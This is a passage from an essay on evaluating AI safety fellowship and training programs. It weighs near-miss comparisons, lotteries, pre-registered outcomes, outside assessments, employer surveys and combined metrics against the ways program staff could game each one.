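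Each of the six causes predicts something that MATS, its funders or independent researchers could check.

| Possible cause | Data needed | Expected result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants gaming tests | Scores from home and from a supervised retest, over several cohorts | The gap between the two scores grows |
| Employer demand | Jobs that applicants hope for, recorded before admission | More applicants over time want highly paid machine-learning jobs |
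| Mentor preference | Ratings and choices by the same mentors, compared with those of new mentors | New mentors give more weight to execution than returning ones do |
| Exhausted pool | Years of interest in AI safety before applying | Long-committed applicants become a smaller share but are as good as before |
| Shift toward experiments | Research topics at other programs and among applicants to mentor | Other programs change at about the same time |
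| Reporting to funders | Grant applications, funders' feedback and dated records of decisions | MATS changes its mentors or admissions after funders ask about a figure |

Several of the expected results could occur together. Employers' demand for machine-learning skill may have influenced the field, the field's experts choose the mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows. In that case, the order of events would matter more than any single comparison.

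Habryka's most striking claim, that half of fellows can't explain the risk MATS exists to reduce, would be much easier to check. The alumnus suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on basic questions such as why training an AI system by reward might lead it to seek power. MATS could give fellows the same test in the last week of the program and have people outside the program grade the answers. The results would show whether Habryka is right about the half, but not whether fellows have got worse, because MATS can't go back and give the 2022 cohort the same test.

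## Ways of reporting that distort less, and what they cost

Better data might have settled part of the argument about MATS cohorts, but any better metric can also become a target. A new way of reporting is worth adopting only if gaming it does less harm than gaming the old one, and if the improvement justifies the money and time it takes.

Evidence about a program's counterfactual impact usually comes from asking participants what they think would have happened without it. An unsigned analysis of MATS alumni data warns that these answers are subjective views, not controlled estimates, and treats them as evidence about the upper bound of the program's impact.

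BlueDot has also compared participants' work before and after its course. It estimated that 18 of the 342 participants in its 2022 course were working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. That is an increase of 105, but 85 of those people had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered AI safety without the course, and that it had helped the 85 find good roles sooner. The course may have added fewer than 20 people or as many as 105. To narrow that range, BlueDot would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't take the course.

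### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Programs that reject hundreds of applicants already have a comparison group on file, the near-miss applicants whose scores fell just below the admission line. Thomas-Walters, whose audit found no program using this group, proposed that programs look them up and report how much more often applicants just above the line were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. This difference estimates p₁ − p₀ from the earlier placement formula, so a program can't improve it merely by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway.

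A direct comparison still slightly overstates the program's effect, because the people it admitted had better scores. Regression discontinuity corrects for this by plotting outcomes against application scores, fitting a line on each side of the cutoff and measuring the jump between the lines at the cutoff. If applicants' prospects change smoothly with their scores, while admission changes abruptly at the cutoff, the jump is the effect of admission. Economists and sociologists have used the method to study early-career research grants and a startup accelerator.

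Much of the necessary data exists. The analysis of MATS selection draws on five cohorts of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni publications. Most people's jobs and papers are online, so the study wouldn't depend on a survey. But applicants supplied their details for an admission decision, not a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters advised programs to get fresh consent or document a legal basis for using the data, and to report nothing about individuals.

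Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. If each group has n people and about half of them find jobs, the standard error of the difference between the groups' job-finding rates is √(0.5/n). At the usual 5% significance level, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Regression discontinuity needs more people because it has to separate the effect of admission from that of the score. If scores are evenly spread and the analyst fits straight lines, it needs four times as many people for the same precision. With the same number of people, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is twice as large.

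| People on each side | Simple comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 percentage points | 51 percentage points |
| 600 | 8 percentage points | 16 percentage points |

In the earlier ten-seat example, the program raised group B's chance of a placement by 40 percentage points and group A's by 10. With 60 people on each side, a simple comparison would usually detect the effect on group B but miss the one on group A. A regression discontinuity design could easily miss both.

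A funder might then wrongly conclude that the program didn't work, as a commenter on the audit feared. If a simple comparison of 60 fellows and 60 near misses found a difference of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to 23 points, which is consistent with both a harmful program and a very good one. Another commenter pointed out that a small study can still inform a decision if the funder combines it with other evidence instead of asking only whether the result is significant.

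Thomas-Walters suggested pooling several programs' data, though the pooled result would be weak evidence about any one of them. A very large program might have enough data on its own. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. With 500 people on each side of the admissions cutoff, a simple comparison could detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in the share who went on to full-time work in the field, or about 5 if only a tenth of each group did. But most of those people wouldn't be near the cutoff, so even SPAR would probably need data from several rounds.

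MATS has a clear numerical cutoff, but it mostly determines which applicants reach the mentors, not who becomes a fellow. If one in ten applicants just above the cutoff eventually got an offer, a fellowship that raised a fellow's chance of getting a job by 40 percentage points would raise the job rate just above the cutoff by only 4 points. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first one left on the waiting list would be better, but MATS would have to combine many short lists made by mentors with different standards.

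Near misses may also get similar help elsewhere, since many people rejected by one fellowship apply again or try others. The comparison therefore measures what a program adds beyond the alternatives, including rival programs. That is useful to a funder considering one grant, but it would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

Rejection may change people too. According to Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025), a team that examined more than 100,000 grant applications concluded that early-career researchers who narrowly missed out often attracted more citations than those funded the first time. The near misses may have worked harder after the setback, or the weaker ones may have given up, leaving a stronger group. A fellowship study should therefore include near misses who left the field, because omitting them would make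 the program look less useful than it was.

If grants depended on comparing participants with near misses, programs would have a reason to neglect the people they rejected. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* distinguishes near misses, whom a program would have taken if it had room, from people it should redirect to a less advanced fellowship. Both groups could benefit from good advice, but a program that helped its near misses find other routes into the field would reduce its measured effect.

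A program could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was favorable, as one commenter warned. Or staff could move someone with a job offer above the cutoff after seeing the scores. An outside analyst who had all the scores could check for this by looking for an unusual number of people just above the cutoff.

Even a study done honestly would measure a program's effect only on applicants near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters acknowledged that such a study would be better for deciding whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60 than whether it should exist. A fellowship could make no difference to the weakest people it admits and still be worth funding for its effect on the three best. If the fellowship's grant depended on the result at the cutoff, staff might shift time from those three to the people who barely got in.

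### Admitting some applicants by lottery

One commenter, who was used to the standards of evidence in global health, suggested that MATS hold a lottery among its best applicants for one round and then follow both the people it admitted and those it didn't. The two groups would have the same scores and prospects on average, so MATS couldn't improve the result by choosing people who were already likely to succeed.

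Kidd objected that there is too little time before advanced AI to risk a cohort, that mentors choose their own fellows, and that MATS's most important results take too long to appear. He argued that even slightly weaker fellows could do a lot of harm, especially by wasting top mentors' time. He thought the findings might help compare fellowships with other ways of improving AI safety, but he didn't expect them to be especially valuable.

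The commenter replied that if the best applicants differ little, the program would lose little by randomizing one round. A trial might also show how a program helps, for instance by getting people more jobs but not better ones. Thomas-Walters thought that Kidd's sense of urgency was a reason to prefer her design, which uses past applicants and doesn't require anyone to change a cohort or wait for new results. Her design answers the objections about mentors and delay well, but a lottery would give more trustworthy results.

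A partial lottery could meet some of Kidd's concerns. For example, MATS could give 100 of 120 places to the mentors' favorites and draw lots for the last 20 among 40 people whom the mentors would accept. If the better half of those 40 would do 10% more valuable work than the rest, the lottery would reduce the cohort's total value by less than 1%. But with only 20 people admitted and 20 turned away by the lottery, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 44 points or more. Six such rounds would lower that threshold to about 18 points, but they would take years and still give a fairly rough answer.

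Some people would consider it unfair for a top applicant to lose a place by chance. Another commenter suggested explaining the lottery in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing that they had reached the final selection. The certificates might also help separate the value of the training from the value of the credential. If losers with a certificate did almost as well as fellows, employers probably cared mainly about the selection.

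Charities sometimes randomize access to their programs. *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (Haushofer and Nerland, 2025) reports early results from a trial of Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan high school graduates study in Germany. Participants' monthly labor income rose by $843 in their first year, adjusted for purchasing power. Malengo aims to reduce poverty, so income is close to its goal. An AI safety job is further from the goal of a fellowship, and a funder can't learn from a lottery whether the people who got those jobs did good research.

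### Choosing the outcome in advance

A near-miss study or a lottery still leaves the program free to choose which result to announce. Thomas-Walters recommended that programs define their outcomes and plan their analysis before anyone sees the data, and publish both with a date. She also wanted the people who classify jobs not to know which applicants the program had admitted. Otherwise they might count consulting work as AI safety when a fellow does it but not when a near miss does.

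ML4Good has tried part of this. It chose the measures for its 2026 impact assessment before surveying alumni, so it could not define success to suit the answers. It also tried to estimate outcomes for people who didn't respond, instead of assuming that they had done as well as those who responded. To improve response rates, ML4Good asks applicants to commit to completing surveys after the bootcamp.

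But the courses had already run by then, and ML4Good's staff presumably knew how some of the participants were doing, so they could have unintentionally picked measures that favored those participants. Choosing the measures before the next cohort starts would prevent this and take little extra work.

Fixing outcomes in advance would also create a new problem, because staff would know throughout the course what they were going to report. If they had promised to count full-time jobs at 12 months, they could encourage participants to put off a PhD until month 13. The report would be more honest, but staff may feel more pressure to run the program to suit the measures. Fixing outcomes works best when the measures are hard to raise without doing something useful, or when staff don't know exactly how a funder will weigh them.

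### Paying an outsider to assess the program

AI Safety Camp hired Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate its impact. Arb looked for alumni whose participation in AI safety research had clearly increased after a camp, and compared their number with the camp's spending. AI Safety Camp announced a preliminary result of one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent.

This measure is more demanding than a count of participants or jobs because it requires a change in what people did. However, according to a passage Thomas-Walters quoted from the assessment, the camp attracts people already interested in the field. Alumni who seemed to become much more active afterward might have done so without it. The cost per added researcher would be $24,000 to $60,000 if half of them would have done so anyway, and $60,000 to $150,000 if four-fifths would have.

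Funders who rewarded this figure would encourage a camp to recruit people who were already about to become active. Someone who had just left a job to start research would look like an excellent result, even if the camp made no difference. The figure would also undervalue helping existing researchers improve.

The camp had an obvious interest in the outcome. It announced the preliminary result in an appeal for donations, which warned that the camp would probably end without new money. One critic objected that the assessment wasn't independent because the camp had commissioned it. This is fair, since an assessor who hopes for more clients may avoid disappointing the current one. But the camp published the whole assessment, when it could have published only the cost per researcher.

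A funder could hire the assessor instead, though a funder that has already given a program millions of dollars also has a reason to hope for good news. Kidd said he would fund an equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, for AI safety if his own conflict of interest weren't so obvious. Assessors may have conflicts too, because in a field this small, anyone with the necessary expertise will probably know some of the people whose programs they assess.

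An outside assessment may have little effect on what a program tells donors. In a later appeal for its tenth edition, AI Safety Camp wrote that its alumni had gone on to take 43 jobs in AI safety. This placement count doesn't show donors how many of those jobs alumni would have found without the camp.

### Asking employers whom they would have hired

With any of these methods, displacement can look like impact. Suppose that without the fellowship, 30 of 60 fellows and 30 of 60 near misses would have found jobs in the field. The fellowship then helps fellows win ten jobs that near misses would otherwise have got. A study would find 40 fellows and 20 near misses in jobs, a difference of 33 percentage points, though the field still has 60 new employees. Even choosing fellows by a perfect lottery would not prevent this error, because fellows would still be taking jobs from the applicants they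 are compared with.

Measuring displacement requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggested asking the hiring manager, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. A program could then report how many alumni took jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone clearly weaker. This would reward programs for training people for hard-to-fill roles, such as managing operations, instead of adding to a large pool of junior researchers.

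Hiring managers may exaggerate the gap between the person they chose and the runner-up because they want to believe they chose well. Some may also favor a program because they mentor its fellows or want it to keep sending them candidates. A program that collected the answers itself could ask only friendly employers. A funder would get better evidence by asking the same questions about everyone its grantees hired, whether or not the person had attended a program.

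One employer's answer is also incomplete. If the runner-up takes a job at another safety organization, the field has not lost them, but they may have displaced somebody there. An evaluator could trace a few of these chains but hardly all of them. Collecting the statistics that Thomas-Walters proposed for the field as a whole would be simpler. These include how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each hire. They can show where displacement is likely, but not whether a particular program caused it.

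These questions take little effort to ask, but the answers are sensitive. A small organization may be reluctant to write down that its new hire was barely better than another candidate, or to discuss rejected candidates with a funder. Employers would probably be more candid with a researcher who promised to publish only totals.

### Sharing records across programs

Pooled studies would be much easier if programs kept compatible records. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants that organizations can use to find promising people. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations* names MATS, GovAI and Horizon as examples of programs that could share leads this way. People will be able to see their profiles, add to them or opt out.

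Kairos was piloting the database with several US organizations when it announced its $50 million grant in 2026, and it expected to expand soon. For now, the main purpose of Talent Commons is to match people with jobs, but Kairos hopes it will later help track the impact of training programs.

A database designed for finding candidates may measure impact poorly. People who want a job have good reason to keep their profiles current, while those who have left the field may opt out or forget about theirs. An analyst who used only current profiles would overestimate placement rates. Kairos would also be recording outcomes for competing programs while running several of its own. An outside group could hold the research data, and programs could agree to keep basic records for every applicant who consents.

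Kairos says it identified the 80 or so placements in its funding announcement by having an AI agent search for past participants who now had full-time AI safety jobs. Staff then checked each case by hand against a fairly strict definition. Several programs could cheaply use the same procedure with one shared definition. But to learn how many placements the agent missed, staff would also need to check a sample of the people it classified as not working in the field.

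In August 2026, Coefficient Giving's careers team wrote that it was considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards for monitoring outcomes. It announced no definitions or timetable, and a different team makes most of the large AI safety training grants.

If Coefficient did set a standard, it could require programs to report on everyone who started, use one definition of a placement and state how many people they couldn't trace. That would make generous counting much harder. But a shared definition would also give every program the same target, whereas today's varied definitions give programs different incentives. If the definition left out independent research, every program would have less reason to support that work. The standard would distort less if it required separate counts for jobs, doctorates, independent research and new organizations, and let each funder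 decide how to weigh them.

### Later follow-up and judgments of research

Most of these methods still count jobs. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could instead assess the research that fellows had produced by the end of a program. This could give a useful answer within weeks and reward fellows who did careful work but hadn't found a job. The panel would have to read the work without knowing who wrote it. To estimate the program's effect, it would also have to read work by applicants who narrowly missed admission.

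Expert review takes a lot of time, however. If three people each spend two hours on the work of each of 120 fellows, the panel needs 720 hours in total, or 18 full-time weeks, that its members could otherwise spend mentoring or doing research. A program could reduce this time by having the panel read the work of 20 randomly chosen fellows. Since nobody would know in advance whose work would be chosen, staff couldn't concentrate on polishing a few projects.

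Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the effect of random disagreement between them. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the average of three reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.56 with the average from three similar reviewers. But averaging doesn't remove a bias the reviewers share. A panel of experimentalists could consistently undervalue theory, and fellows would soon learn to choose experiments the panel would probably like.

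Judging programs later gives important work more time to emerge. The commenter who proposed the lottery noted that studies in global health often follow people for three to five years. By then, a PhD would no longer look like a failure to find a job, and temporary posts created to improve a figure would have ended. However, a program that changed its curriculum in 2026 might not learn the result until 2031. Its staff and purpose might have changed by that point, and many alumni would probably have stopped answering its messages. MATS's 2024 survey missed more than half of its alumni, though the most recent cohort it covered had finished less than a year before.

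Kairos now believes that its most promising participants begin to have an impact after about 5 to 9 months, rather than the 1 to 3 years it estimated earlier. If so, funders could learn something useful fairly soon. But Kairos bases this on how quickly a select group moves into AI safety, including people who drop out of university to do so. This is evidence that they start sooner, but it doesn't show that their research is better. A program could report early outcomes while a smaller, slower study checked whether those outcomes predicted good work.

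### Using several measures

Combining measures can help even if each is flawed. In the earlier model, where research depth was worth three times as much as placement help, a unit of effort aimed only at placements produced a value of 1 out of a possible 3.16. If the funder added a rating of research depth and weighted it equally, staff who cared only about the two measures would divide their effort equally between them and produce a value of 2.83. This would remove most of the loss, even though the funder still gave research depth too little weight.

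Adding a second measure helps only if staff have to do something different to raise it. Manheim warns that adding metrics may not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. A program could report placements, average salaries and the number of alumni at famous laboratories, but career coaching could raise all three. A blind rating of research would be a more useful addition, even if it were quite noisy.

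Manheim also suggests asking how people might game a metric before adopting it. A funder could ask a program manager how she would raise her program's placement rate by 20 percentage points in a month without helping anyone. She would probably think of loose definitions, missing survey responses and temporary jobs much sooner than an outsider. The exercise takes an afternoon, but it may give the manager ideas for gaming the metric.

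Keeping the measures or their weights secret makes gaming harder, but secrets tend to leak. As Manheim notes, people can infer what matters from who receives rewards, so secrecy works better for a measure that is used once and then changed. Programs could easily work out what Coefficient values by comparing the grants it makes every year, and those with friends at the funder would probably do so first.

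A funder could choose outcomes in advance and still keep secrecy, though the two seem to conflict. It might publish a list of six acceptable outcomes before a cohort begins, then draw two at random to measure after the cohort ends. The program couldn't choose its best results, and staff wouldn't know which two to pursue. This would also cost less than measuring all six. But a program could do well on four outcomes and lose funding because the draw picked the other two, which small programs in particular may find hard to accept.

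Funders could also set a minimum standard and not reward programs for exceeding it. For example, a funder might require a program to trace 80% of the people who started and to show that a reasonable share went on to relevant work. Most good programs would then no longer be under pressure to raise their placement numbers, but programs just below the standard would be under more pressure than before. A limit can also become a target. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which tried to schedule flight crews as close to the cap as possible after regulators capped their working hours.

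### Grants based on judgment

A funder can also stop using outcome targets and decide what to fund by reading the work, talking to participants and judging the staff. Programs can then support a fellow who needs three years to answer a hard question, and nobody has to worry that one bad cohort will lower a published rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a flat wage supports grants made this way when the most valuable work is the hardest to measure.

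But programs then have a reason to impress the grantmaker, who may know little about what participants experience. Manheim lists currying favor as a risk of relying on human judgment. Staff might spend more time at conferences with funders, adopt research priorities that a funder likes, or avoid criticizing it in public. These changes would be harder to detect than a loosely defined placement. They would also favor founders already in funders' social circles over equally good founders outside them.

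A written estimate still depends on judgment, but it can make that judgment easier to examine. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents a model with public code. A reader who checked the code couldn't find an assumption that some researchers were ten times as productive as others, because all the ability settings seemed to be 1. The reader may have missed something, but could raise the question because the code was public. Most of the judgment had gone into settings like these, which someone reading only the final estimate would not have seen.

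Funders could also check their own predictions later. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a review of a grant for New Incentives, which pays families in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. Staff found that the grant had been about twice as cost-effective as they had expected, because of economies of scale and efforts to cut costs, but also because Nigeria's currency fell. Publishing these reasons let readers see that part of the success was luck.

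An AI safety funder could do the same for training grants without setting the program a target. When it made a grant, it would write down what it expected to happen and why, then publish its prediction and the result a few years later. The funder would still have to choose which results to look at, and programs might try to influence that choice. But if grants to programs run by the grantmakers' friends kept falling short of the funder's predictions while other grants did not, both the funder and outsiders would have evidence of favoritism.
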